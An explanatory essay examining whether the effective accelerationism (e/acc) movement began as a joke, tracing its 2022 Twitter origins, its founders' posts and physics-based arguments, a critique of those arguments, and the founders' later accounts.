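# Did effective accelerationism (e/acc) begin as a joke?

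## What e/acc is and what the claim says

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement whose supporters want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. A few friends who posted under pseudonyms named it on Twitter at the end of May 2022, and by late 2023 its supporters included well-known investors. People who mention e/acc often add that it began as a joke, but they mean different things by that. Some are referring to the pun in the name, some to the founders' silly pseudonyms, and others think that nobody believed any of it at first.

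### What the movement wants

In *The Automation Race*, a New York Times column of December 2023, Kevin Roose described e/acc supporters as people who want AI to move ahead with no guardrails or gatekeepers and who oppose regulation. They want developers to publish AI software openly so that a few big corporations do not control it, and they think the benefits of AI far outweigh its harms. They call anyone who wants to slow down a "decel" and anyone who expects a catastrophe a "doomer".

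*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which two of the founders published in July 2022, argues against regulation by comparing an economy to a population under natural selection. A population adapts faster when its members differ more, and by analogy a society finds uses for a new technology faster when many people try many things with it. On this view, top-down rules slow adaptation by reducing that variety, even when the rule-makers mean well.

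The founders are less reckless about safety than their slogans suggest. In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis in early 2024, Nadia Asparouhova reported that two of them had repeatedly supported work on alignment, which tries to make AI serve human welfare. They objected to fear as the main guide for technology. Their views on the survival of the human species are stranger. The July notes express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and in them one founder counts himself among the "post-humanists", who expect and welcome intelligence leaving biological bodies behind.

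Not everyone who identifies with e/acc wants that, or has even thought about it. Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, asked in *What is up with e/acc* (2026) whether the movement had any shared worldview. She had encountered both the hope that a very powerful AI will destroy us because it is better than us, and the view that AI is unimpressive, therefore safe, and would benefit from faster development. These views conflict, so it is hard to ask whether e/acc's ideas were meant seriously without first specifying which ideas, and whose.

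### The four accounts

In late May 2022, a Twitter user called creatine_cycle posted that he had "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys, nbd" (no big deal) and tagged three other accounts. *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, reproduces the tweet, which is the closest thing e/acc has to a list of founders.

The best known of the four is Beff Jezos, whose name swaps the initials of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a French-Canadian physicist who had worked at Google and now runs Extropic, a company developing AI hardware. Bayeslord, whose name refers to the Bayes of probability theory, wrote the July notes with Jezos. Zestular, who also went by "swarthy", published the founding post, the first long definition of e/acc, on the newsletter platform Substack on 31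 May 2022. Creatine_cycle, who appeared on Twitter as "jayden", took his handle from muscle chemistry. Roose calls these names "inside-joke pseudonyms".

### The two halves of the name

"Effective" comes from effective altruism, or EA, a movement that encourages people to do the most good they can with their money and skills. An article on Techdirt dates its formal start to February 2012, when Toby Ord, Will MacAskill and two colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. EA began with evidence-based giving to charity, but in recent years part of it has turned to the danger that AI might destroy humanity. E/acc objected to this part, and the July notes criticize the "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.

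The quarrel with EA extended to charity as well. Mother Jones quotes a post by Beff Jezos that begins "Giving money to charity is a waste" and advises readers to invest in inspiring startups instead. So the name keeps the word "effective" but drops the altruism. Journalists have noticed the mockery in it. Asparouhova calls the name "a jab against EA". In December 2023, Business Insider called e/acc "a riff" on EA and added that its exact origins remained unclear, in a passage reproduced in *Effective X* on the linguistics blog Language Log.

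"Accelerationism" is older than e/acc and has a darker history. It covers a family of theories that call for speeding up capitalism and technology to transform society, and its central figure is the British philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s Land led a circle of theorists at the University of Warwick who imagined capitalism as a force with its own momentum, ending in machines that surpass and eliminate humanity. Land's *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) argues that the destruction of capitalism cannot be distinguished from its intensification: "The auto-destruction of capitalism is what capitalism is." Land later endorsed far-right ideas about race and authoritarianism. E/acc took the notion of a "technocapital singularity", the point where market-driven technology outruns human control, and made it cheerful. The philosopher Vincent Le's *The no-human future* (2026)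 distinguishes Land's "much darker" vision from that of the "tech bros" who now use the word. Older accelerationists responded to e/acc with scorn. Xenogothic's blog post *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses it as rebranded market optimism without the revolutionary feeling.

Accelerationism acquired several labels between Land and e/acc. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for an anti-capitalist accelerationism of the left, opposed to the pro-capitalist kind on the right. Twitter users tagged the camps l/acc for left, r/acc for right, and u/acc for "unconditional", which took neither side. A reader commenting under Grace's post remembers "a whole Cambrian explosion of them before e/acc", with about ten posters each. Anyone who had seen these tags appear could take e/acc for another one. The political scientist Samo Burja more or less did, writing on Twitter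 that accelerationism was now "just a buzzword".

Some people who used the tags were serious, even though the tags looked flippant. Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, for example, is a piece of political theory which argues that squeezing accelerationism into left and right is "a confused step backwards". Zestular seems to have expected people to confuse e/acc with effective altruism or right-accelerationism, since the founding post, according to Know Your Meme, argues that it is neither.

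### How people have put the claim

The outright claim that e/acc began as a joke circulates mostly as hearsay. The same unnamed reader of Grace's post put it most bluntly, writing in 2026 that e/acc "was started as a joke" and that "cranks, hucksters, and fools" did most of the promoting. The reader gave no source and did not say who made the joke. Grace suspects something different, that people who mainly enjoy trolling took up the label because it makes such a good villain. That would explain why some people joined e/acc, but not how it began.

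Two participants shared their impressions in a similar exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread called *What are some good critiques of e/acc*. One wrote, "Wait, I thought e/acc was ironic." The other answered that its adherents "mostly seem earnest, authentic, and serious in their intent".

Writers who put their names to a statement have tended to say something narrower:

- Roose wrote in December 2023 that e/acc "began as a cheeky response" to effective altruism. A cheeky response is still a response, and his column goes on to set out what the movement believes.
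- Asparouhova reported in early 2024 that Beff Jezos "admits that his initial announcement was a bit of a 'shitpost'", meaning a deliberately unserious or provocative post. Of all these statements it is the only one that goes back to somebody who was there, and it covers the announcement alone.
- *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, calls Beff Jezos "an aptly named satirical account". The same essay describes what the account posted as "optimistic odes" to AI and finds a real spirit of rebellion in the people who followed it.

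Casual versions of the story rely heavily on the word "meme". The podcast Rocketship's *e/acc* (2023) asked in an episode title whether "a meme" could pave the way to utopia.

### Four claims in one

These statements are about different things, so they don't conflict. The claim that e/acc began as a joke combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The name was a joke. What matters here is who proposed it, what they had in mind, and whether their friends laughed. A perfectly serious movement can have a pun for a name.
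2. The announcement was a joke. This concerns the tweets and the founding post of 31 May and 1 June 2022. The texts survive, so anyone can judge their tone, and there is Jezos's admission to set beside them. The difficulty is that a person can announce a real thing in a silly voice.
3. The personas were comic. The pseudonyms come close to settling this by themselves. What they leave open is how far the comedy went. A satirist in the strict sense voices opinions he rejects in order to make them look ridiculous, and a man who calls himself Beff Jezos may or may not be doing that.
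4. The ideas were not meant. On this reading the founders did not believe, when they published it, that faster technology is good and that regulating AI does harm. Good evidence would be whether they argued the same way before the name existed, whether they defended the ideas at length when a one-liner would have done, and whether they have since acted on them at some cost to themselves.

The fourth could be false even if the first three are true. Most people who repeat the story to dismiss e/acc need the fourth to be true, but any evidence they cite usually bears on one of the others.

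The claim is about how e/acc began, so it would not be refuted by showing that a founder was plainly serious by the end of 2023. He might have started it for fun and talked himself into it, a path that people online call post-ironic. What the founders wrote in 2022 or said before then therefore counts for more than what they remembered afterwards. Their later accounts may also be slanted, because a founder has a motive to play the joke down when he wants a hearing for his philosophy and to play it up when he is under attack for wanting machines to replace us.

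### Memes, jokes and sincerity

A meme does not have to be funny. Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976 for anything that spreads from mind to mind by imitation, including tunes, catchphrases and beliefs. The humorous picture with a caption is a later and narrower sense. *A Guide to Understanding Accelerationism, the Ideology of the Apocalypse*, an article in the magazine 421, introduces accelerationism as a philosophical current, a political ideology and a meme, "All three at once." Even Know Your Meme, a website about memes, defines e/acc as "an ideology and movement". Jezos himself has called it "a memetic optimism virus", describing how he hoped it would spread.

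A joking form also doesn't show that the content is insincere. In January 2023 a Twitter user called Chris posted a short video with the words "E/acc shitpost, I'm trying man". In it, an anguished warning that we must cut our energy use or die is met with the reply that mankind is ingenious and "can invent a new world of abundance". Chris called the video a shitpost, but the joke is in the delivery, and the argument is a fair summary of what e/acc's supporters say when they are serious.

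The inference fails in the other direction too. Joking gives speakers cover, since they can tell anyone who objects that they missed the joke, and people sometimes strike a pose that is neither funny nor sincere. Another reader of Grace's post, commenting on a forum copy of *What is up with e/acc*, saw e/acc as part of a right-wing fashion for signalling "that you had no morals at all". If the commenter is right about some adherents, they were insincere without joking.

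Sometimes the form of a statement doesn't show whether it is a joke. In October 2022 the Twitter user growing_daniel reported that an e/acc adherent at a meetup had told him the movement's point was "letting the robots win and murder us" and explore the galaxy without us. Daniel took this at face value and was disgusted. The adherent may have been teasing him. But the July notes, which had appeared three months earlier, contain a serious argument that intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars, though they don't mention murder.

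## From late-night Twitter conversations to two Substack posts, 2021 to July 2022

### The Spaces

E/acc grew out of conversations on Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind Beff Jezos, was then working on a secret project at Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot technology. The secrecy kept him from socialising even with colleagues. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), the transcript of a later Space, he recalled going to these rooms to find like-minded people in tech. He said the 3 a.m. conversations took place in 2021, the second year of the pandemic, when everyone seemed gloomy about the future, and compared them to hunters talking round a campfire.

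Bayeslord remembered much the same thing in early 2023, in a Twitter Space with the investor Marc Andreessen that survives as a loose transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. The conversations took place at 3 or 4 a.m., with five or ten people in the room, or at most about twenty. In the same Space, Jezos said they talked about "the meaning of life and where this is all going". They asked whether the heat death of the universe made everything pointless, and why competition and capitalism might be good on balance. They also bonded over complaints about effective altruists, AI safety researchers and "hall monitors", meaning anyone who wanted to run other people's lives. By bayeslord's account, they spent a month or two putting into words beliefs they already held but had no label for.

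One of these conversations almost certainly took place in January 2022. Bayeslord said in early 2023 that the two of them had discussed a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom "last January", when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, a major funder of effective altruism, was gaining political influence. That description fits January 2022 rather than January 2023, because Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022.

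Bostrom's 2019 paper sets out the "vulnerable world hypothesis", that some future invention might make mass destruction so easy that civilization could survive only with far stronger policing and global government. Bayeslord paraphrased this as a recommendation for a "global panopticon", which is harsher than the original, since Bostrom was arguing about what safety would require if the world is vulnerable. But bayeslord had taken the paper seriously when it came out, and after COVID that kind of government looked more likely. "I just don't want to live in a panopticon" expresses an ordinary political fear and isn't trolling.

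### 31 May and 1 June 2022

The name became public on 31 May 2022, when zestular suggested it in reply to creatine_cycle's tweet about inventing a philosophy "with the boys". A screenshot on Know Your Meme shows the reply at 12:12 a.m. but no time zone, so it may still have been the evening of 30 May in California. The order of the two tweets fits bayeslord's memory that the beliefs came before the label.

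Jezos's own announcement, which he later called a bit of a shitpost, also dates from May. It began "Introducing effective accelerationism". The New Atlantis reports that in it he called e/acc a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". "Schizo" is Twitter slang for wild, unfiltered posting that finds hidden patterns everywhere, so Jezos was making fun of his own crowd.

By 3:20 a.m. on 1 June he sounded angrier. He wrote that e/acc is what you get when machine-learning engineers have had enough of "technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers. He told readers, "Help unleash the beast, or get out of the way."

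The day before, he had also replied to a user called BlochChinas, and this reply is better evidence of what he believed than either slogan. He wrote that the friends' conversation had "focused on post-humanist angles", that a "fractal optimization algorithm" had created life, intelligence and every larger organization, and that e/acc aimed to expand that algorithm's scope. He was already making the core of his July argument within a day or so of the name, so he didn't invent the physics later to make a popular joke look serious.

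Zestular published the founding post, which embeds this reply, the same day in a newsletter called "swarthy's sensibles". Near the top, the post quotes Nick Land's description of accelerationism as "simply the self-awareness of capitalism". It then lists ten numbered theses, with tweets between them. Know Your Meme's screenshots preserve eight of the theses.

According to the first thesis, humanity's overarching goal is "to preserve the light of consciousness", a phrase that also appears in the 2018 Elon Musk tweet embedded beside it. The next two hold that technology and market forces, or "technocapital", are growing in power and that nobody can stop them. In the sixth, zestular concedes that as technology advances "it becomes easier to extinguish all conscious life", but adds that stalling progress is risky too. This is close to Bostrom's premise, though zestular draws the opposite conclusion.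 According to the eighth, whoever first ushers in and controls AI will have "immense agency over the future of consciousness". The tenth defines e/acc as ideas and practices meant to "maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity", so that new forms of consciousness can flourish.

If nobody can stop technocapital, it is not obvious why it needs a movement. Zestular's answer seems to be that people can still affect when the change comes and who steers it. Zestular's ninth thesis, written all in capitals, is that humans have agency "RIGHT NOW". Bayeslord made the point less triumphantly in a tweet of 30 May, which the post also embeds: "I am a bit apprehensive about all of this", but "the train isn't slowing down". That apprehension suggests the tweet was not meant as a joke.

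Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes more lines from what she calls the e/acc manifesto. One describes the universe as "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands", which she says the manifesto bases on the second law of thermodynamics. Another matches the tenth thesis word for word, so she was almost certainly reading the founding post. If so, zestular was drawing on thermodynamics in May as well.

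### Who wrote the two posts

Judging by the evidence from 2022, Zestular wrote the founding post. It appeared on swarthy's own Substack, where the Internet Archive copied it on 2 June. Six weeks later, Jezos and bayeslord sent their readers to "the original post by Swarthy". Some later accounts name all four friends as its authors, probably because creatine_cycle's tweet tagged everyone. Crediting all four is fair for the ideas, which came out of shared conversations.

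Verdon's own recollection is harder to reconcile with this account. In the 2024 Space he mentioned a first blog post on "my original substack", which he had apparently lost access to, though AlphaGrowth's machine-made transcript is garbled at this point. He may have had an earlier Substack that has vanished, or he may have confused it with his first Twitter account, @BasedBeff, which he did lose. He said Twitter locked him out for posting that COVID came from a laboratory, and that he couldn't get back in because he had signed up with a disposable email address. He can't have meant the newsletter that carried the July notes, because Reletter's directory page *Beff's Newsletter* lists only two issues of it, a one-line placeholder and the notes themselves. He credited swarthy in 2022, when the events were fresh, and that should count for more than a remark made two years later.

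The second post, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, came out on 10 July 2022 under the names of Jezos and bayeslord. Jezos probably did most of the writing, since the text recommends "recent posts by Bayeslord" as though bayeslord were someone else. Verdon also said in 2024 that the post started as notes for himself while he was founding his company and thinking about thermodynamics.

### From thermodynamics to capitalism

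The July notes are a list of bullet points, which their authors describe as "quickly put together", and in which they try to argue from physics to politics. The argument relies on the concepts of free energy and entropy. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the chemical energy in food or petrol. Entropy is roughly a measure of how spread out energy and matter are, and under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall.

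Jezos and bayeslord's argument starts with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with a steady supply of outside energy can rearrange itself to absorb and disperse that energy better. They think life began this way. Because two living things capture more free energy than one, they treat replication and evolution as special cases of the same process. In their account, intelligence speeds up the process, because a creature that recognises patterns can find resources without waiting for its descendants to evolve, and consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.

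People then form "meta-organisms" such as states and corporations, which compete for resources. Under capitalism, resources tend to go to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilization as a whole. "Capitalism is hence a form of intelligence," Jezos and bayeslord conclude, crediting Land with a similar view in a footnote. The role of e/acc is to speed up this process.

E/acc's starting point in physics is more respectable than it may sound. Living systems obey the second law of thermodynamics "exceptionally well" and keep their structure while doing so, according to *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), a paper on the physics of self-organising systems. A cat, for example, maintains its body by turning food into heat. The paper calls the common claim that living things resist the law "something of a sleight of hand". Jezos and bayeslord go much further and write that the universe "exponentially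 favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.

### The Crooks relation

Their authority for the word "exponentially" is something they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No single theorem goes by that name, which runs together three related results. The one that matters here is due to the physicist Gavin Crooks. It compares the probability that a small system goes through some sequence of changes with the probability that it goes through the same sequence backwards:

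P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔS / k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy that the forward process produces in the system and its surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, a very small quantity that sets the scale for individual molecules. If a process produces 10k of entropy, the ratio is exp(10), so the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. 10k is tiny on a human scale; at body temperature it corresponds to roughly half the energy that a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its chemical fuel. For anything large enough to see, the ratio is so large that nobody ever sees a broken egg reassemble itself.

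So the exponential is real, and it does favour entropy. But it ranks a process against its own reversal, whereas Jezos and bayeslord need to rank one future against another. Suppose that A and B are two different things that could happen from the same starting point. Dividing the Crooks relation for A by the one for B gives:

P(A) / P(B) = exp((ΔS_A − ΔS_B) / k) × P(A reversed) / P(B reversed)

The theorem does not fix the last factor, which can outweigh everything else. Suppose A produces 10k of entropy and B produces 20k. The exponential alone would make B 22,000 times likelier than A. But if the reversal of A is a million times likelier than the reversal of B, A is still about 45 times likelier than B, despite producing half the entropy. A wooden chair, for example, would produce a lot of entropy by burning, yet it can stand in a room full of oxygen for a century because nothing heats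 it enough to ignite it.

Even if nature did favour whatever disperses energy fastest, that would not have to be anything intelligent. The sun gives off as much energy in one second as humanity, at its present rate, uses in about 600,000 years. Jezos and bayeslord get past this difficulty by switching from entropy to utility, even though a forest fire increases entropy without producing utility. Near the top of their list, they say matter converts free energy "to more entropy". Further down, when they discuss civilizations, they write of "converting it to utility".

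### Fisher's theorem and central control

The case against regulation has a different scientific basis, Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection". As Jezos and bayeslord state it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. If half of an economy's firms grow by 10 percent a year and the other half, of equal total size, grow by 30 percent, average growth is 20 percent. After a year the faster firms make up more of the economy, so the average rises to about 20.8 percent. If every firm had grown by 20 percent, the average would have stayed the same.

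This is sounder than their use of Crooks, but the theorem covers only the change from selection on inherited differences in a fixed environment, and new technologies constantly alter the environment. "Fitness" here also means only growth, so a company that grows by poisoning a river counts as fit. The bigger problem is that variance helps a population only if the population survives the bad outcomes. Jezos half admitted this in the Space with Andreessen. "There's more potential for downside, sure," he said, according to diyhpl.us, but there was more potential for upside too, which will not reassure anyone who thinks the downside includes extinction.

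The rest of Jezos and bayeslord's case doesn't depend on biology. They argue that regulators see only part of a complicated system, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt official at the top can do damage all the way down. Even total surveillance would not be enough, they say, because officials would still have to work with models simple enough for a human to understand. This is a version of Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning, and it is the strongest part of the July notes, at least for mistakes that a society can notice and correct. As an alternative, they suggest in a footnote an "archipelago" of network states, a concept from the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan. Each state would have its own rules and compete for members and capital.

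### The "will of the universe"

Jezos and bayeslord describe how they think the universe works, then write that e/acc "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'" by leaning into its supposed bias towards larger and smarter civilizations. Philosophers since David Hume have objected to this kind of step, because what people ought to do does not follow from facts alone.

A reader made the objection in a comment under the notes, using the example of a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but thinks this would be wrong. The doctor believes the universe wills her to die so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can feed younger living things, and spends the whole visit explaining nitrogen mineralization. The chemistry could all be correct and still not give the doctor a reason to refuse treatment.

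Other people have also derived ethics from thermodynamics, with different results. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a study of the meaning of life in a cosmic setting, traces the idea to the chemist and Nobel laureate Wilhelm Ostwald, whose "thermodynamic imperative" of 1912 began "Waste not free energy". A later writer, Freitas, thought living beings had a mission to "reduce the universe to order". Jezos and bayeslord, by contrast, call it "more optimal" for life to turn free energy into entropy faster. They all appeal to the same physics, so their disagreement must come from something else. Ostwald's example also shows that basing a morality on heat and energy doesn't mean someone is joking, even if it looks eccentric.

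Jezos and bayeslord don't mention the is–ought problem by name, but their text suggests two possible replies. The first is that selection will determine the outcome regardless of what anyone prefers. They write that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" and that keeping humanity in a static equilibrium is "a recipe for catastrophic failure". This may be good advice for people who want to survive, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to help the winner, just as a forecast of who will win a war isn't a reason to join that side.

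The second reply is better. Several of their recommendations begin with "if" or "in order to". For example, they say that if we want more intelligence in the universe, we should not insist on the human form, and that in order to maintain life, we will need energy from beyond the solar system. These recommendations assume a value at the start, as zestular's first thesis did openly, rather than deriving it from physics. But the argument then gives people who start from a different value, such as the survival of their own children, no reason to accept its conclusion.

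Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that AI could kill everyone. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz reports Yudkowsky's view that he and Jezos do not seem to disagree about which actions lead to which outcomes, but about whether the same outcome is terrible, as Yudkowsky believes, or good, as Jezos does.

Whether the machines that replace us will be conscious, however, is a factual question that matters a great deal, because the founders say they value consciousness. If those machines feel nothing, the founders will have failed by their own standard. Jezos and bayeslord dismiss this worry in a single bullet point, writing that "zombie" intelligences will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post identified this as a central crux, and another wanted evidence from both sides of the debate, but the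 July notes contain none.

### The joke on the wrapper

The July notes have little humour, and nearly all of it is in the descriptions of the newsletter and its author. The newsletter advertises "Schizo thoughts about effective accelerationism", and in the author's biography, which Reletter reproduces, Jezos calls himself an "ML technology brother". The notes themselves are a long, dry list about variance, hierarchies and free energy.

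Another commenter under Mowshowitz's post accused Jezos of deliberately hiding his point under "layers of irony and nonsense technobabble". The technobabble charge is partly fair, given the invented name for a theorem and the switch from entropy to utility. The irony is much harder to find. Effective altruists were the obvious people for these two to parody, but the pair don't imitate them at all. They mention effective altruists once, as an example of people who would slow progress down, and spell out the initials in a footnote.

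The passage on leaving biology behind makes it unlikely, though still possible, that the whole thing is deadpan. Someone who only wanted recruits would have left this view out, since it was the most likely to repel readers, and someone who was joking would have pushed it further. Jezos and bayeslord instead attributed the post-humanism to "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)", a distinction people draw when they expect others to hold them to what they write.

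## How the founders have told the story, 2023 to 2026

The founders' texts from 2022 contain little humour, but two of them later used the words "troll", "joke" and "shitpost" about what they had done. They seem to have said most of this while still anonymous. Jezos has kept telling the story since Forbes published his real name in December 2023, and his version has become more solemn.

### The Space with Andreessen, March 2023

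The earliest account comes from the Space with Marc Andreessen in March 2023, about nine months after the naming. Neither founder had been identified. The typed notes on diyhpl.us have typos, gaps and question marks in place of some speakers' names. The wording is probably close to what people said. The New Atlantis quotes a sentence from a Space that same month, about talented engineers "crushed by top-down bureaucracy", and it matches the notes almost word for word. (This is a weaker check if Asparouhova was working from the same notes.)

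Asked how e/acc got started, Jezos first said that he had been working on "some nugget of it" for his "whole life to some extent". He said that thinking about the heat death of the universe can turn physicists into nihilists, and that he had escaped nihilism by trying to understand the forces that produced life and intelligence. He then talked about the friends and their shared dislike of effective altruists. "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," he said, and he credited "Zesty" (zestular) with the name.

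Zestular wasn't there to confirm this, and bayeslord said Zestular was taking a break from Twitter. So the evidence that the name was meant to annoy effective altruists comes from a friend of the person who thought of it. It is still good evidence, because the friend was part of the conversation and the pun is obvious.

Bayeslord then said "We put a joke label on it", which is the statement that best supports the story that e/acc began as a joke. But "it" referred to a "latent belief structure that was there already", so bayeslord was describing a joke label for real beliefs. The joke was apparently about more than effective altruism. Bayeslord immediately added that accelerationism was "a little controversial" on the left after some unflattering news coverage, so part of the fun may have been using a word with a bad reputation.

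According to bayeslord, the label's success surprised the founders. They were busy people who didn't want to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals", so they published their principles and left like-minded readers to recognise them. This kept the movement vague and gave critics little to attack, which helped it spread, though bayeslord said they did this "unintentionally".

A few minutes later Jezos described the same events as a plan. He said e/acc "was designed as a memetic warfare weapon of positivity" and called it the "inverse design" of a culture, which means deciding how you want people to behave and then working out what culture would make them behave that way. He said he did this because talented friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much about AI doom, and he had heard of some who took their own lives.

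These two accounts are partly compatible, because people who design something to spread may still be surprised when it does. But they differ on the vagueness and on how much anyone planned. I find no reason in the notes to think that either man was lying, but bayeslord's version is easier to believe, since people rarely call their own success an accident when they could take credit for it.

Speakers gave two more explanations of the name before the Space ended. Jezos said that people should find the most useful thing they can do for the "techno-capital machine" and be effective at it: "That's why it's called effective accelerationism." Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, suggested that "effective" distinguished e/acc from earlier accelerationists, who expected capitalism to break under its own contradictions, whereas e/acc's supporters expect it to keep producing benefits.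 These sound like meanings that people found in the name afterwards. A pun can have several meanings, but zestular had offered this one in a quick reply to a friend's tweet.

### The "shitpost"

Jezos's admission about the announcement is harder to interpret, because Asparouhova paraphrases it, quoting only the word "shitpost", and doesn't say when or in what context he made it. He may have been talking about the tone, the content or the whole idea of announcing a philosophy on Twitter.

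The tone is the part most likely to have been a joke. In the tweet, Jezos wrote, "We hope you join us in this new endeavour," as a company might when introducing a product, though he was speaking for a few people who talked to each other at 3 a.m. The grandeur is funny, but he may well have meant the invitation.

Asparouhova's other quotations from him are earnest. On a later Space he said that engineers at big technology companies were learning to hate themselves because everyone told them they were bad. He wanted an ideology that would make heroes of "the engineers and builders". On the podcast Moment of Zen he described e/acc as a way for builders to express how they feel about their part in civilization and to be happy in their daily lives. He seems to have had no trouble calling the announcement a shitpost while describing the movement this way.

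### Forbes identifies Verdon

On 1 December 2023, Forbes published an article by Emily Baker-White that named Guillaume Verdon as the man behind Beff Jezos. The reporters had compared public facts about Verdon with what Jezos had disclosed about himself, which was a fair amount. The New Atlantis describes Jezos as a theoretical physicist who quit a big technology company after three years, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and bought $100,000 worth of computer chips to start a company.

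Forbes also had the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compare recordings of Jezos and Verdon speaking. The comparison gave a ratio of 2,954,870 to 1 in favour of a match. Such a ratio is normally how many times more probable the similarity would be if one man made both recordings than if two people did. The probability that Verdon was Jezos also depends on how many candidates there were. If any of three million people could have been Jezos, the ratio would only bring the odds to about even. If the biographical facts had already cut the list to a hundred, the odds would be about 30,000 to 1.

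Verdon confirmed that he was Jezos, and four weeks later he told his side to the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to Fridman, in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, the reporters had also gone through company filings, looked at Verdon's private Facebook account and contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. Verdon said he went public "because they had me cornered at that point".

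In the Forbes interview, Verdon separated himself from his character. The newsletter Studio Dirt quotes him as saying that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that Jezos was so intense because intensity is "what gets algorithmically amplified". He also said that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has to engineer it to go viral, which restated his "weapon of positivity" idea in milder language. Deana, summarising the interview for the newsletter Boys Club, thought it showed a man who was "in on the joke" about his over-the-top persona but very serious about speeding up AI.

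The day after Forbes published his name, Pirate Wires (2023) objected that Forbes had done so against his wishes and had used an interview he gave "under extreme emotional duress". Pirate Wires also reported that Baker-White and the Forbes editors had judged the story to be in the "public interest". Fortune (2023) was unsure what to call the disclosure and wrote of "identifying (or 'doxing')" him, doxing being slang for exposing somebody's private details online.

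Verdon told Fridman that anonymity had let him criticise powerful AI companies, and that these companies now knew "where to apply pressure to silence me". He had also wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job or record. As he understood it, reaching 50,000 followers had made him a matter of public interest, and he asked where the line was.

The number of followers is a weak reason for identifying Jezos. A better one is that well-known investors had adopted his label, and he was campaigning against AI regulation while founding an AI hardware company under his real name, Verdon. Readers couldn't weigh that business interest without knowing who he was. This doesn't answer his point about pressure, which would apply to any critic with an employer or investors.

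His statements to Forbes may also be less reliable because his investors had just learned about his other identity, which gave him good reason to present Jezos as an act and himself as harmless. But he said much the same about the persona in 2026, when nobody was forcing him to explain it.

### The April Fools' joke was something else

Verdon has also said that his business selling NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns an item such as a picture, started as an April Fools' joke and became "post-ironic". The NFTs had a quantum physics theme, and the profits helped to pay for his AI company, which is why articles about Beff Jezos mention the business. His remark could be mistaken for an admission about e/acc, but the friends named e/acc at the end of May.

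The quotation shows that Verdon could start something as a joke and then continue it seriously, but it is not evidence that he did so with e/acc.

### Fridman, December 2023

A week after the Forbes article, Verdon and bayeslord discussed it on the Upstream podcast episode *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). The long interview with Fridman followed on 29 December. Its human-made transcript carries a note that it may contain errors, but it is far cleaner than the records of the Twitter Spaces.

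Fridman introduced @BasedBeffJezos as "basically a meme account that started a movement with a philosophy behind it", and asked Verdon to describe his two characters. Verdon began with his career. He had hoped to find a few equations that described the whole universe, had moved from black holes to quantum computing, and had then decided that thermodynamics was the physics most relevant to life. He said he opened the anonymous account to try these ideas out on societies and economies. He also wanted relief from the pressure of being accountable for everything he said, because he had noticed that restricting his speech was restricting his thoughts.

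He also said that pessimism was spreading in late 2021 and early 2022 because algorithms amplified it. He considered this dangerous because pessimism is "hyperstitious", from hyperstition, a belief that helps to bring about what it describes. In his view, people will make the future they expect, whether it is better or worse. So he "felt a responsibility" to engineer a movement of "viral optimism".

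There is no mention of trolling in this answer. Fridman was the one who brought up effective altruism, calling the name "effective accelerationism" "a play, a resistance to" it. He also mentioned that Jezos admires Jeff Bezos as one of the most important people alive, so the pseudonym wasn't a satire of him.

Whether e/acc began as a joke matters less than it seems to if one accepts the theory of hyperstition, which holds that an idea comes true because enough people repeat it. Someone who believes this has a practical reason to joke, since a silly post that reaches a million readers would do more for the cause than a careful essay that reaches a hundred.

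### A life's mission, February 2024

Verdon gave his most personal account in a Space on 4 February 2024, speaking under his own name. AlphaGrowth's transcript of it is the worst of the set. It has no speaker labels and turns "Beff Jezos" into "BEF jailers", so its exact wording should be given little weight. Verdon also told listeners that he was "just riffing here totally unprepared".

He said that since he was seven or eight he had been on a mission to understand the laws of physics, then identify the technologies or actions that could do most for the growth of civilization, and then work on them. Studying physics was the first phase, graduate school and Google X were part of the second, and his company was the third.

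Verdon called e/acc an "extra mission" rather than one of the phases. He took it on when he realised that culture decides which technologies people buy and vote for. He said he and his friends "needed to engineer" a virus of optimism, and joked that he had since been a memetic "warlord" in his breaks and at night. He also mentioned the deaths again, this time placing them among "friends of friends" in or near effective altruism.

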